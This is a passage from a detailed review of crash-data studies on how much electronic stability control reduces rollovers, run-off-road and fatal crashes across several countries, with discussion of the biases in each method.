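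The results for police-reported crashes are similar and are based on far more data. Run-off-road crashes fell by 45 percent for cars and 72 percent for LTVs, and rollovers by 64 and 85 percent. At-fault collisions fell by 13 and 16 percent, and crashes of every kind by 8 and 10 percent. All of these reductions are statistically significant. Dang averaged the seven states' results instead of pooling their crashes, because a state where police report even minor crashes would otherwise have dominated the total. Run-off-road crashes fell in every state for both kinds of vehicle. The smallest reduction was 28 percent, for cars in Florida, and the largest was 81 percent, for Mercedes-Benz SUVs in California.

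### How well the pattern fits the mechanism

The reductions are largest in rollovers and in light trucks and vans (LTVs), as expected from how the system works, and much smaller in collisions with other vehicles. Among fatal run-off-road crashes of cars, rollovers fell three times as much as crashes that were neither rollovers nor side impacts. More careful owners might also run off the road less, but their care would not easily explain the larger drop in rollovers.

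Some early General Motors systems provide a more direct test because they could brake only the front wheels, and so could correct oversteer but not understeer. In the police-reported crashes from six states, these systems cut run-off-road crashes by 33 percent, while systems that could brake all four wheels cut them by 48 percent. The difference is statistically significant, though something else about General Motors cars could explain it. The simpler systems did better in fatal crashes, cutting run-off-road crashes by 61 percent, compared with 39 percent for the four-wheel systems. But the 61 percent figure is based on only 16 run-off-road crashes with ESC, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

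*Has Electronic Stability Control Reduced Rollover Crashes?* (2019) applies induced exposure to US rollovers from 2006 to 2015, grouped by what led to them. Loss of control played a part in 30 percent. ESC cut those rollovers by 51 percent and all rollovers by 13 percent. Halving the loss-of-control rollovers would cut the total by 15 percent, so the overall reduction is close to what one would expect if ESC prevented rollovers only by preventing skids. The 13 percent figure is far below Dang's, partly because Dang counted only single-vehicle crashes in which the vehicle rolled over first.

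Crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and animals show no clear pattern. Fatal crashes of this type rose by 36 percent for cars, with bounds from a 5 percent reduction to a 95 percent increase. In the police-reported data, they fell by a statistically significant 26 percent for cars and rose by a nonsignificant 11 percent for LTVs. Dang concluded that there was not enough data to draw a conclusion. Even if the rise in fatal crashes were real, it would amount to about 18 extra crashes in this sample, compared with about 85 fewer in which a car ran off the road.

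Among LTVs, fatal crashes in a leftover category, which includes hitting parked cars, being struck by falling objects and catching fire, rose from 6 without ESC to 9 with it. Because the comparison crashes fell, that is an apparent increase of 142 percent, with a chi-square of 2.78. It would have counted as significant harm if NHTSA had applied its lenient threshold of 2.71 to harm as well as benefit. With only 15 crashes, the increase is much more likely to be noise, but the same caution should apply to any benefit that only just passes the threshold.

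### Other differences between the cars

An induced exposure estimate includes the effect of any change between the older and newer cars that affected relevant crashes more than comparison crashes. For example, Toyota made ESC standard on the 4Runner in 2001 and redesigned the car for 2003. The redesigned 4Runner was harder to tip, so it would have rolled over less even without ESC. Dang left out the 2003 and 2004 models on the recommendation of Charles Farmer, who reviewed a draft of the study.

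Some doubtful comparisons remained. Infiniti's new SUVs had no earlier versions, so the study compared them with an older Infiniti, the QX4. The Range Rovers with and without ESC belonged to different generations. Eleven of the car models and eleven of the LTVs had closely matched versions before and after ESC, but the rest matched less closely.

Age could also affect the comparison, because the cars without ESC are nearly always older. If older cars have worse tyres or less careful owners, they might run off the road more, and the difference would look like an effect of ESC. Paul Green and John Woodrooffe of the University of Michigan tested this in 2006, using FARS crashes from 1995 to 2003. The Safety Record's *New Study Confirms Effectiveness of ESC* (2006) reports that ESC cut fatal single-vehicle crashes by 30 percent for cars and 49 percent for SUVs. When Green and Woodrooffe kept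 only vehicles up to three years old, the reductions rose to 35 and nearly 52 percent. If age had been inflating the results, the reductions should have shrunk. Dang also found no significant effect of age.

Green and Woodrooffe's Michigan study found a 40 percent reduction in fatal rollovers for cars and a 73 percent reduction for SUVs. Dang found a 70 percent reduction for cars. Both car figures come from the same national database, but they cover different models and years. The gap between them is a fair indication of how uncertain the early figures for rare crashes were.

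Differences in seat belt use are another possible source of error. Dang (2004), the preliminary version of the NHTSA study, found that 58 percent of occupants in fatal single-vehicle crashes of SUVs with ESC wore belts, against 49 percent in those without it. This difference might have exaggerated the benefit for SUVs, but nine percentage points cannot account for most of a 63 percent reduction. Belt use was about equal in cars with and without ESC.

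For the final study, Dang also ran a regression that adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the make of vehicle, the type of road and whether it was dark. It estimated that ESC cut fatal run-off-road crashes by 54 percent for cars and 68 percent for LTVs. Dang took this as a sign that the simple tables are not biased in favour of ESC. The LTV figure barely changed, which is reassuring. The figure for cars rose from 36 to 54 percent, outside the original confidence bounds, even though the regression used almost the same number of crashes. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because adjusting for strong predictors tends to push this kind of odds ratio further from 1 even when the two groups are well matched. The 54 percent figure is therefore not clearly the better estimate.

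Even with these checks, the sample was not typical of passenger vehicles. In the 2004 version, 61 percent of the cars were Mercedes-Benzes or BMWs, and 78 percent of the SUVs were Toyotas or Lexuses. The 2007 study still had no pickups or minivans. Owners' wealth alone cannot explain the result, because the study compares a Mercedes with ESC to a Mercedes without it. But the result might not apply to a 19-year-old in a cheap hatchback. Dang expected that it would, because European studies had found large benefits across a wider range of cars.

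### Slippery roads in Sweden and Britain

Swedish researchers were among the first to apply induced exposure to ESC. In *The effectiveness of ESP (Electronic Stability Program) in reducing real life accidents*, Lie, Tingvall and colleagues (2004) studied injury crashes from 2000 to 2002, using rear-end collisions on dry roads as the comparison. They estimated that ESC cut all other injury crashes by 22 percent, with a margin of error of 21 percentage points, so the result only just excludes no effect. They found a benefit in small front-wheel-drive cars and in large cars with front- or rear-wheel drive, which is some evidence that it is not limited to luxury cars.

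The team's 2006 follow-up added crashes from 1998, 1999, 2003 and 2004. The estimated overall reduction fell to 17 percent, but the margin of error shrank to 9 points, so the evidence for some effect became stronger. For serious and fatal loss-of-control crashes, the reduction was 56 percent on wet roads and 49 percent on ice or snow.

Thomas used Britain's national database of injury crashes for 2002 to 2004, which included about 8,700 cars with ESC and 41,000 of their predecessors without it. The comparison crashes were those in which the car was nearly stationary, such as when parking, reversing or waiting to turn. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, cites a larger 2007 analysis by Frampton and Thomas. According to RoSPA, they estimated that fitting ESC to every car would prevent about 7,800 crashes and save £959 million. They put the reduction at 7 percent for all injury crashes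 and 25 percent for fatal ones.

This table shows the estimated reductions by road surface.

| Study and type of crash | Dry | Wet | Snow or ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie and colleagues, injury crashes | not given | 32% | 38% |
| Swedish follow-up, serious and fatal loss-of-control crashes | not given | 56% | 49% |
| Thomas, fatal and serious crashes | 9% | 34% | 53% |
| Frampton and Thomas, all injury crashes | 5% | 9% | 20% |
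| Frampton and Thomas, serious crashes | 3% | 22% | not given |

Both British studies found more benefit on slippery roads than on dry ones, as NHTSA had expected. It is much less clear whether ESC helps more on ice or in rain. The Swedish margins of error are 23 to 30 points, so the small differences between those columns mean little.

The road surface also explains much of why the overall reductions in the British studies are so small. Two-thirds of the crashes Thomas studied happened on dry roads and only 2 percent on snow or ice, so a 25 percent reduction on snow and ice lowers total crashes by only half a percent. Frampton and Thomas found much larger effects on the types of crash that ESC should prevent. Single-vehicle crashes fell by 27 percent and crashes in which a car overturned fell by 36 percent. Serious crashes in which a car overturned fell by 59 percent.

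Some of the British results don't fit this pattern. Thomas found 22 percent more fatal crashes on dry roads among cars with ESC, and 38 percent more fatal side impacts. Large off-road vehicles, which were expected to benefit most, had 24 percent more crashes. The two increases in fatal crashes were not statistically significant, and breaking a sample into this many groups will usually produce a few odd figures. Thomas also warns that the newer cars protected their occupants better in a crash, which could explain some of the drop in deaths and serious injuries but not the drop in crashes.

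### When ESC changes the comparison crashes

All these estimates depend on ESC having no effect on the comparison crashes. If ESC multiplies the risk of a relevant crash by R and the risk of a comparison crash by Q, the method measures R/Q rather than R.

Suppose ESC actually cuts run-off-road crashes by 35 percent, so R is 0.65. If it also prevents a tenth of the comparison crashes, Q is 0.9 and the measured ratio is 0.72, an apparent reduction of only 28 percent. If it instead causes a tenth more comparison crashes, Q is 1.1 and the measured ratio is 0.59, an apparent reduction of 41 percent. This bias is dangerous when a device has no effect on run-off-road crashes but increases comparison crashes, because it will then appear to prevent run-off-road crashes.

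The early American studies probably underestimated the effect of ESC. Dang's 2004 study used every collision between vehicles as a comparison crash, including those in which the driver with ESC was at fault. In five states, cars without ESC had 1,483 single-vehicle crashes and 19,444 collisions, and cars with it had 699 and 14,090. The ratio of single-vehicle crashes to collisions was therefore 35 percent lower for cars with ESC, and the reduction for SUVs was 67 percent. Because ESC should also prevent some at-fault collisions, the true reductions in single-vehicle crashes may be larger.

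Green and Woodrooffe used collisions between vehicles in the same way for their fatal crashes. *The effectiveness of electronic stability control in reducing real-world crashes* (2007), a review of studies from six countries, reports that ESC had little or no effect on such collisions overall but cut fatal ones by 17 to 38 percent. If ESC prevents even 17 percent of fatal collisions between vehicles, Green and Woodrooffe's estimate of 30 percent for single-vehicle crashes of cars should be about 42 percent.

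In the 2007 study's fatal counts, adding all the other collisions between vehicles to the comparison crashes lowers the estimated reduction in run-off-road crashes from 36 to 31 percent for cars and from 70 to 65 percent for LTVs. The estimated benefit is large with either comparison. NHTSA continued to use collisions in which the driver was not at fault as the comparison in its later reports.

An error that exaggerated ESC's benefit would be more worrying. Perhaps drivers with ESC brake later or follow more closely, and so have more of the comparison crashes. For this to explain the whole 2007 result, ESC would have to increase comparison crashes by 55 percent in cars and more than triple them in LTVs. The British comparison crashes are harder to distort this way, because bolder driving doesn't make a car more likely to be hit while parked. If bolder driving causes extra run-off-road crashes,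 the results already reflect them, because they count as relevant crashes.

In 2004, Dang checked for an increase without using the comparison crashes, by calculating crashes per 100,000 registered vehicles per year. Single-vehicle crashes were significantly less frequent with ESC. Collisions between vehicles had not risen and appeared to have fallen.

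## Comparing crash rates per registered vehicle and per kilometre

Dang used registration figures only as a check, but other researchers based their studies on them. They divided crashes by registered cars and compared the rates for cars with and without ESC. This method needs no comparison crashes, so it still works if ESC changes how often a driver is hit from behind, or if police officers blame the wrong driver. It also measures the change in crashes of every kind, including any extra ones that bolder driving causes.

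Its weakness is mileage, because registration records show how many cars there are but not how far they go. Let R be the crash risk per kilometre with ESC divided by the risk without it, and let m₁ and m₀ be the distances that the average car with and without ESC covers in a year. The method then measures

rate ratio = R × m₁/m₀

Suppose ESC cuts the crash risk per kilometre by 40 percent, but people drive cars with ESC 10 percent further. Their crash rate per registered vehicle is then 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66 times that of cars without ESC, so the reduction looks like 34 percent. Induced exposure avoids this problem. If it gives a similar answer to the comparison per registered vehicle, then, barring a coincidence, neither mileage nor a change in the comparison crashes is distorting the result much. Both methods can still share an error, for example if safer drivers choose cars with ESC or newer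 cars are safer for some other reason.

### Toyota's study in Japan

Aga and Okada (2003), in *Analysis of vehicle stability control (VSC)'s effectiveness from accident data*, compared accidents per vehicle in use per year. VSC is Toyota's name for ESC. According to af Wåhlberg and Dorn, they used police records from 1994 to 2001 for three Toyota models, with about 390,000 vehicle-years for cars with ESC and 980,000 for cars without it. (One car on the road for one year is one vehicle-year.)

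Cars with ESC had about 35 percent fewer single-car accidents and 30 percent fewer head-on collisions with other cars. For more severe accidents, the reductions were about 50 and 40 percent, respectively. The head-on result makes sense because a skid can carry a car into the oncoming lane.

Aga and Okada gave no confidence intervals. Their study covered 863 crashes with ESC and 2,058 without, only some of which were single-car accidents. If there were, say, 200 single-car accidents with ESC and 770 without, the 95 percent interval around the 35 percent reduction would run from about 24 to 44 percent, which would rule out chance as the whole explanation. The figures for severe accidents must be less certain because there were fewer of them.

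Both authors worked for Toyota, which sold the cars, and Toyota itself presented their next study in 2004 (Safety Research & Strategies, 2004). The company did not control the police records, but it could choose which models to study and whether to publish. Still, that next study, *Characteristics of Vehicle Stability Control's Effectiveness* (Aga and Okada, 2004), reports that the system helped when a driver misjudged a situation or handled the car badly, but had little effect when the driver had failed to notice the danger. A later evaluation using data from Japan's Institute for Traffic Accident Research and Data Analysis estimated the drop in single-car and head-on crashes at about 36 percent (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Results From the Survey on Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC)*, 2008).

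### Farmer's three American studies

Charles Farmer did three studies of the same kind for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Car insurers fund the institute, so it has an interest in fewer crashes but not in selling ESC. For the first study, in 2004, he used two years of police-reported crashes from seven states and three years of fatal crashes nationwide. He compared cars that had ESC as standard with earlier versions of the same models. The earlier and later versions were physically identical apart from ESC, according to Insurance-Canada.ca's *Electronic Stability Control Effectively Reduces Single-Vehicle Crash Risk* (2004), which reproduces the institute's announcement.

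Unlike Dang, Farmer kept models on which ESC was optional, and counted them as cars without ESC because very few buyers had paid for it. This makes ESC look slightly less effective than it is. If one buyer in ten had chosen it, a true reduction of 41 percent would appear as about 38 percent.

The 2006 study added another year of crashes and three more states, and the 2010 study covered fatal crashes from 1999 to 2008. The table gives the reductions, with the first study's 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

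| Type of crash | 2004 study | 2006 study | 2010 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-vehicle, all severities | 41% (33 to 48) | 41% | not studied |
| All crashes, all severities | 7% (3 to 10) | 2% | not studied |
| Single-vehicle, fatal | 56% (39 to 68) | 56% | 49% |
| Multiple-vehicle, fatal | 17% (not significant) | 32% | 20% |
| All fatal crashes | 34% (21 to 45) | 43% | 33% |

These rates directly test the main assumption behind induced exposure, that ESC does not add to the comparison crashes. A 41 percent fall in single-vehicle crashes lowers the total by about 6 percent, which is nearly all of the 7 percent drop Farmer found in 2004, so collisions between vehicles hardly changed. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn's 2 percent drop for 2006 fits the assumption less well, because by the same arithmetic other crashes would have risen by about 4 percent. But a rise that small could not explain Dang's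 results.

Farmer's 2004 result for all police-reported crashes is also close to Dang's 8 percent for cars and 10 percent for LTVs. The two agree less on fatal crashes of cars, where Farmer's 2010 estimate is a 30 percent reduction and Dang's is 14 percent, which was not statistically significant. Both took their fatal crashes from the same national database and studied many of the same models, so any agreement between them is stronger evidence for their methods than for their data.

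ESC should help SUVs more than cars, and in 2006 Farmer had enough data to test this. Single-vehicle crashes of all severities fell by 49 percent for SUVs and 33 percent for cars, a statistically significant difference. Fatal single-vehicle crashes fell by 59 percent for SUVs and 53 percent for cars, a difference that could be due to chance. Fatal single-vehicle rollovers fell by similar amounts, 80 percent for SUVs and 77 percent for cars.

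The institute also checked insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports. Insurance-Canada.ca's *Electronic Stability Control Could Prevent Nearly One-Third Of All Fatal Crashes* (2006) reports that losses under collision coverage, which pays for damage to the policyholder's own car, were about 15 percent lower with ESC than for the same models without it. Claims for damage to other people's property and the frequency of injury claims hardly changed. The first two results are expected, because a driver who skids into a tree mostly damages their own car. The injury result is more disappointing, although most injury claims probably follow minor collisions between cars, which ESC seldom prevents.

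The estimate for all fatal crashes fell by ten percentage points between 2006 and 2010. Anne McCartt, the institute's head of research, was not certain why, but in CarAdvice's *Electronic stability control still a life saver* she suggests that the first cars with ESC were sports and luxury models, whose owners drove faster and more aggressively and so got into more of the skids that ESC corrects. This is plausible, since the percentage depends on how many of a car's crashes begin with a skid. But the 2006 figure may instead have been high by chance, since the 2010 figure is almost the same as the 2004 figure, and the interval for 2004 includes all three estimates.

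### Allowing for the age of the cars

In Farmer's study, as in Dang's, the cars with ESC were newer than those without it. This age difference could bias a comparison of crashes per registered car in either direction. People tend to drive newer cars further, which raises the number of crashes per registered car and hides some of ESC's benefit. If the older cars had worse tyres or less careful owners, ESC would look more effective than it is.

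Farmer limited the age difference between cars with and without ESC before adjusting for it. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Effects of Electronic Stability Control on Fatal Crash Risk* (2013) describes how he did this in the last study. He chose models that went from having no ESC to having it as standard in the next model year, with no other significant design change. He used at most the last four model years without ESC and the first four with it. For each model, he multiplied the crash rate of the older version by the number of registered cars with ESC to get the number of crashes expected if ESC had no effect. He then divided the total actual crashes across all models by the total expected. He also adjusted the estimates for the remaining age difference.

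A hypothetical example shows how much adjusting for vehicle age can matter. Suppose the older version of a model has 200 crashes in 400,000 vehicle-years, and the newer version, with ESC, has 100 in 300,000. At the older version's rate, the newer one would have had 150 crashes, so the reduction is 33 percent. Now suppose that among models that did not change, cars as new as the ESC version have 5 percent fewer crashes per vehicle-year than cars as old as the earlier version. The expected number drops to 142.5 and the reduction to 30 percent. Age would have to make a difference far larger than 5 percent to account for a 41 percent fall in single-vehicle crashes.

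Adjusting for the cars' age does not measure how far each group was driven. af Wåhlberg and Dorn object that Farmer seems to assume that cars with and without ESC had equal exposure to risk. If the newer cars were driven further, his estimates of ESC's benefit are too low.

### Crashes per kilometre in Finland

In *Crash risk of ESC-fitted passenger cars*, Koisaari, Kari and colleagues (2019) calculated crashes per kilometre using mileage from Finland's vehicle register. They counted only crashes from 2009 to 2013 in which the driver of the car was at fault. This table shows unadjusted rates calculated from their totals.

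| | With ESC | Without ESC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration years | 3.35 million | 5.84 million | |
| Distance driven | 89.3 billion km | 72.4 billion km | |
| Distance per car per year | 26,600 km | 12,400 km | +115% |
| Injury crashes | 8,827 | 21,437 | |
| Injury crashes per 1,000 registration years | 2.6 | 3.7 | −28% |
| Injury crashes per million km | 0.10 | 0.30 | −67% |
| Fatal crashes | 97 | 377 | |
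| Fatal crashes per million registration years | 29 | 65 | −55% |
| Fatal crashes per billion km | 1.1 | 5.2 | −79% |

The cars with ESC were driven more than twice as far in a year, so the reduction in injury crashes is 28 percent per registered car but 67 percent per kilometre. Koisaari's later doctoral thesis gives reductions of 29 percent for injury crashes and 58 percent for fatal ones, according to Aalto University's *Increasing automation reduces but does not eliminate car crashes* (2019). These are close to the reductions per registered car.

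After adjusting for the owner's age and sex and the car's mass, the team found that cars with ESC had 64 percent fewer run-off-road injury crashes per kilometre (95 percent interval 61 to 67) and 82 percent fewer fatal ones (65 to 91), excluding suicides and sudden illness. Among the studies af Wåhlberg and Dorn collected, the Finnish reductions are the largest for six kinds of crash.

ESC cannot have caused all of this difference. The clearest sign is that fatal at-fault collisions with other vehicles were 67 percent rarer per kilometre in the Finnish cars with ESC, while the other four estimates for fatal multiple-vehicle crashes in the same collection are reductions of 8 to 16 percent. Many of these collisions involve no skid, so something else must have made the newer cars or their drivers safer.

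One likely cause is that Koisaari and colleagues compared all cars with ESC to all cars without it, rather than comparing versions of the same model with and without it. The cars without ESC were older and protected people less well in a crash. In American data, NHTSA found that a smaller proportion of occupants die in newer vehicles. As Thomas warned about the British results, better protection by itself reduces deaths. It also keeps some crashes out of the injury data. Koisaari and colleagues attribute the lower risk to both ESC and these protective features.

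Counting kilometres corrects for how far people drive but not for where they drive, which also affects the crash rate. A car that covers 26,600 kilometres a year probably spends much of that distance on main roads, where there are fewer injuries per kilometre than in towns. Koisaari makes this point about electric cars in *Tutkimus*, a report from LVK, Finland's motor insurers' centre. Electric cars go further each year than cars with combustion engines and do more of their driving on highways, so Koisaari warns against drawing direct conclusions about vehicle safety from their lower crash rate. The same warning applies to the ESC study.

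### Crashes per registered vehicle in Australia and New Zealand

A 2021 study by Keall and Newstead also compared all cars with ESC to all cars without it, but used crash rates per registered vehicle. af Wåhlberg and Dorn report that the study covered about 145,000 crashes of vehicles with ESC and 91,000 of vehicles without, from 2008 to 2017. Vehicles with ESC had a 64 percent lower rollover rate but only a 9 percent lower overall crash rate.

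These two figures are compatible, because rollovers are a small part of all crashes. Part of the gap between 9 percent here and 67 percent in Finland comes from what the researchers counted. Keall and Newstead's total includes every kind of crash in the police records, many of which ESC could not have prevented, while the Finnish figure covers only injury crashes that the driver caused.

Mileage could account for much of the rest. If cars with ESC in Australia and New Zealand had also been driven 2.15 times as far as cars without it, a 9 percent reduction per vehicle would be a 58 percent reduction per kilometre. The real difference in distance may well be smaller, but the calculation shows that two studies can report very different benefits even if ESC works equally well in both places.

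An earlier study from the same region allows a better comparison between methods. *Follow Up Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control Effectiveness in Australasia* (Scully and Newstead, 2010) used induced exposure on matching versions of the same models. Before adjustment, it found 46 percent fewer rollovers and 3 percent fewer crashes overall. Both studies suggest a large effect on rollovers and a small effect on total crashes. Keall and Newstead did not match models, so their larger figures may partly reflect other improvements in newer cars.

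## Later US evaluations on ordinary cars, 2011 to 2025

The early American studies could not show whether ESC is as effective in a pickup or a cheap family car as in a Mercedes. NHTSA repeated its measurement in 2011, 2014 and 2025, as ESC spread to ordinary vehicles. The later estimates of how much ESC reduces rollovers are lower than those of 2007 but still large.

### More SUVs in 2011, but few ordinary cars

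Sivinski (2011), in *Crash Prevention Effectiveness of Light-Vehicle Electronic Stability Control*, used the same method as Dang and the same kinds of comparison crashes. For fatal crashes from 1997 to 2009, he compared up to two model years before each vehicle gained ESC with up to two after. He dropped Dang's looser matches, such as the ordinary Volkswagen Beetle with the Beetle Turbo S, and added 25 models, including the Ford Explorer, Honda CR-V and Jeep Grand Cherokee.

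Only four of the 25 were cars, all sporty: the Honda S2000, Honda Civic Si, Mercedes SLK and Subaru Impreza WRX. The fatal crash data contain 351 comparison crashes for cars, almost the same as Dang's 349, but 1,913 for LTVs, up from 248. The 2011 report is therefore a much better test than Dang's for LTVs, but not for cars.

Sivinski also produced NHTSA's first nationally representative estimates for crashes of all severities, using the General Estimates System, a sample of police-reported crashes in which each case is weighted by the number of crashes it represents. ESC cut first-event rollovers by 67 percent (95 percent interval 51 to 78), single-vehicle crashes by 50 percent (42 to 58) and all crashes by 6 percent (2 to 10). Sivinski found no reduction in at-fault collisions with other vehicles, whereas Dang had found reductions of 13 percent for cars and 16 percent for LTVs in seven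 states, so any benefit in these collisions is doubtful.

Many of the comparison crashes were dry-road collisions in which a police officer had judged the driver not at fault. Sivinski repeated the analysis of police-reported crashes without these collisions, and the results hardly changed.

He estimated that ESC cut all fatal crashes by 23 percent for cars and 20 percent for LTVs, but by only 18 percent for the two combined. The combined figure is calculated correctly, but it is lower than both because the group with ESC has a larger share of cars. Cars supplied 12 percent of the comparison crashes without ESC and 22 percent of those with it. Without ESC, cars had 2.7 other fatal crashes for every comparison crash, while LTVs had 1.8. The larger share of cars therefore raises the combined ratio with ESC and hides some of the benefit, so the separate figures are the better guide.

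### Comparing vehicles before either group had ESC

As a check, Sivinski then moved the comparison back two years, so that neither the older nor the newer vehicles had ESC. If nothing else was making the vehicles safer, the ratio of relevant crashes to comparison crashes should have stayed the same.

For several LTV models, it fell significantly. Sivinski found no obvious cause but suspected many small improvements in stability. If these continued while ESC was being introduced, his estimates of ESC's effect included theirs. He did not correct for this because he had no reason to think the improvements continued at the same pace.

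Improvements other than ESC could explain much of the measured reduction in at-fault fatal collisions, but little of the reduction in fatal rollovers unless they were very large. Suppose they would have cut relevant LTV crashes by 10 percent without ESC. The measured odds ratio for fatal rollovers, 0.26, would become 0.26 / 0.9 = 0.29, and the reduction would shrink from 74 to 71 percent. For at-fault fatal collisions, it would shrink from 21 to 12 percent.

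### The 2014 update

By the 2010 model year, most new vehicles were available with ESC, including cheaper, high-selling cars and pickups. In *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, Kahane (2014) used fatal crashes from 1994 to 2011 involving 59 car models and 54 LTV models that had gained ESC. He included at most three model years before and three after each model gained ESC, and trimmed them so that each model had roughly twice as many fatal crashes without ESC as with it. This keeps the mix of models similar in the two groups, which guards against the kind of distortion in Sivinski's combined figure.

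Many LTVs gained ESC and rollover curtains at about the same time. The curtains are air bags that cover the side windows in a rollover. If a curtain saves everyone inside, the crash doesn't appear in FARS, which can make ESC look more effective than it is. Kahane therefore left 19 LTV models and one car model out of the rollover analysis, and dropped some model years of others.

The table compares the three reports' estimates for fatal crashes. Brackets show 95 percent intervals, and a negative number means an increase. Dang gave 90 percent bounds, so the 95 percent intervals for her estimates are new calculations from her crash counts.

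| Fatal crashes | Dang, 2007 | Sivinski, 2011 | Kahane, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-event rollovers, cars | 70% (40 to 85) | 56% (24 to 75) | 60% (49 to 68) |
| First-event rollovers, LTVs | 88% (74 to 94) | 74% (65 to 81) | 74% (68 to 79) |
| All single-vehicle crashes, cars* | 36% (14 to 52) | 50% (32 to 63) | 38% (30 to 45) |
| All single-vehicle crashes, LTVs* | 63% (44 to 76) | 55% (46 to 62) | 56% (50 to 61) |
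| At-fault collisions, cars | 19% (−9 to 40) | 18% (−12 to 40) | 16% (4 to 26) |
| At-fault collisions, LTVs | 34% (−1 to 57) | 21% (6 to 33) | 16% (8 to 24) |
| Number of first-event rollovers, cars | 48 | 70 | 451 |
| Number of first-event rollovers, LTVs | 114 | 508 | 961 |

*Excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and animals.

The 2014 estimates are the most precise, especially for cars, for which Kahane had data on more than nine times as many rollovers as Dang. They also resolve an odd result from 2011, when ESC appeared to prevent a slightly larger share of fatal impacts with fixed objects in cars (47 percent) than in LTVs (45 percent). Kahane calls the car figure "implausibly high" and attributes it to too little data. He found that ESC prevented 31 percent of fatal single-vehicle crashes other than first-event rollovers in cars and 45 percent in LTVs, though this category is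 similar rather than identical to impacts with fixed objects.

More data also made the possible harm to pedestrians and cyclists look smaller. Dang had found 36 percent more fatal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and animals among cars with ESC. Sivinski found 9 percent more and kept the category on a watch list, because ESC tempers the driver's steering and so might hinder an emergency swerve. Kahane, who counted people but not animals, found 6 percent fewer for cars and 11 percent more for LTVs. None of these changes is statistically significant. Kahane points out that in most such crashes the driver had not lost control, so there is little reason to expect ESC to have an effect.

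The matching 74 percent figures for LTV rollovers mostly show that the result does not depend on details such as how many model years to include. They are not independent confirmation, because Kahane's crashes include most of the years that Sivinski used and both reports use the same method.

### Why the rollover estimates fell

For cars, chance could easily explain the drop from 70 to 60 percent. Dang's interval is so wide that Kahane's fits entirely inside it.

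The drop from 88 to 74 percent for LTVs is harder to dismiss. The two intervals overlap only between 74 and 79 percent. If the samples were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about 6 percent of the time, but they share some crashes, so that figure is rough. Dang's estimate also depended on only eight rollovers of LTVs with ESC.

Sivinski suggests that LTVs might benefit less than in 2007 because later models were more stable to begin with and his sample had more compact SUVs. A vehicle that is harder to tip may stay on its wheels after a skid, leaving fewer rollovers for ESC to prevent. Newer LTV models tended to show smaller effects, but the differences were not statistically significant, and he could not identify a single cause.

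Better matching may also have lowered the estimates. Dang's comparisons could span eight model years, which left more time for other improvements to inflate the apparent benefit of ESC. Sivinski's test on vehicles without ESC suggests that such improvements occurred. The later, lower figures are therefore better, and NHTSA uses Kahane's to estimate how many lives ESC has saved.

### The 2025 evaluation

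*Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (Webb, 2025) again used the General Estimates System, with crashes from 2013 to 2015. NHTSA had listed 136 models that gained ESC without other major safety or body changes at the same time. Webb could use 122 of them, including the Toyota Corolla, Ford Focus and Ford F-150 pickup. Of the four reports, this one covers the most ordinary mix of vehicles.

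Webb compared first-event rollovers of single vehicles with all other police-reported crashes. This new comparison group avoids any judgement about who was at fault, but it includes some types of crash that ESC helps prevent. The effect on the result is small. About 10 percent of the crashes were other single-vehicle crashes, such as running into a tree. If ESC cuts those by 40 percent, the comparison group shrinks slightly, and an apparent 48 percent reduction in rollovers should really be about 50 percent.

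Webb's main estimate comes from a log-binomial regression, which models the logarithm of the probability p that a crash is a first-event rollover:

ln p = −5.52 − 0.65·E + 0.54·T + 0.044·S

E is 1 for a vehicle with ESC and 0 for one without. T is 1 for an LTV and 0 for a car, and S is the speed before the crash in miles per hour. For two vehicles of the same type at the same speed, ESC multiplies the probability by e^(−0.65), or 0.523, a reduction of 47.7 percent with a 95 percent interval of 16 to 67 percent. The interval is wide because the sample contains only 217 rollovers, each representing about 63 real ones.

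Webb also ran a logistic regression, which models the odds of a rollover, p / (1 − p), instead of the probability, p. Fewer than 1 percent of the crashes are rollovers, so the two models should give similar reductions. The odds ratio is 0.516, a reduction of 48.4 percent, which is close to the main estimate of 47.7 percent. The abstract and conclusions mistakenly give the reduction as 51.6 percent, which is the share of the odds that remains with ESC. In Webb's example of a car at 55 mph, the odds fall from 0.0252 to 0.0130, or by 48.4 percent. The error does not affect the main estimate.

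### What adjusting for speed does

In Webb's weighted totals, 9,755 of 804,094 crashed vehicles without ESC had a first-event rollover (1.21 percent), compared with 3,908 of 764,370 with ESC (0.51 percent). The unadjusted reduction is 1 − 0.51/1.21, or 58 percent, which is ten percentage points more than the adjusted reduction.

Vehicle type explains little of this gap, because LTVs made up 45 percent of the vehicles without ESC and 41 percent of those with it. Most of the gap must come from speed. In the regression, each extra mile per hour raises the probability of a rollover by 4.5 percent, so the gap would arise if the vehicles with ESC were travelling about 4 mph slower on average before they crashed.

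Whether to adjust for that difference depends on its cause. If people simply drove the older vehicles faster, ESC did not cause the difference, and 48 percent is the better estimate. But ESC prevents skids, which often happen at high speed, so the crashes that remain should be slower on average. Adjusting for speed then removes part of the real benefit. Sivinski's estimate of 67 percent for police-reported rollovers is not adjusted for speed, so Webb's 58 percent is the fairer comparison.

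Speed also limits what ESC can do. By Webb's figures, a crash at 65 mph with ESC is about as likely to be a rollover as one at 50 mph without it. This fits with the finding in *Has Electronic Stability Control Reduced Rollover Crashes?* that driving too fast for the conditions was the most common reason ESC failed to prevent a rollover after a loss of control.

Webb's regression leaves out the 51 percent of vehicles for which police recorded no speed, which is the weakest part of the analysis. Webb assumes the speeds are missing randomly, having found no reason to think otherwise. The estimate could be wrong if, for example, police recorded speeds more often after rollovers, especially those of older vehicles. ESC also had a statistically significant effect in a simpler model without speed, so the missing data cast more doubt on the size of the benefit than on its existence.

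Webb also explains that the report evaluates ESC in general, not NHTSA's legal standard. Webb did not check whether each vehicle's system met the required performance, but credits the standard with the 47.7 percent reduction in one sentence of the results. Many of the vehicles got ESC before the requirement began to take effect in September 2008, so much of the measured benefit came from systems that carmakers had fitted voluntarily.

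The crashes were ten years old when NHTSA published the report. Webb chose crashes from 2013 to 2015 partly because later files would have contained too few of the older vehicles. Newer data cannot easily replace them, because every new light vehicle has needed ESC since the 2012 model year, and a car designed after that has no earlier version without ESC to compare it with.

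## Pooled results and the case that the effect is overstated

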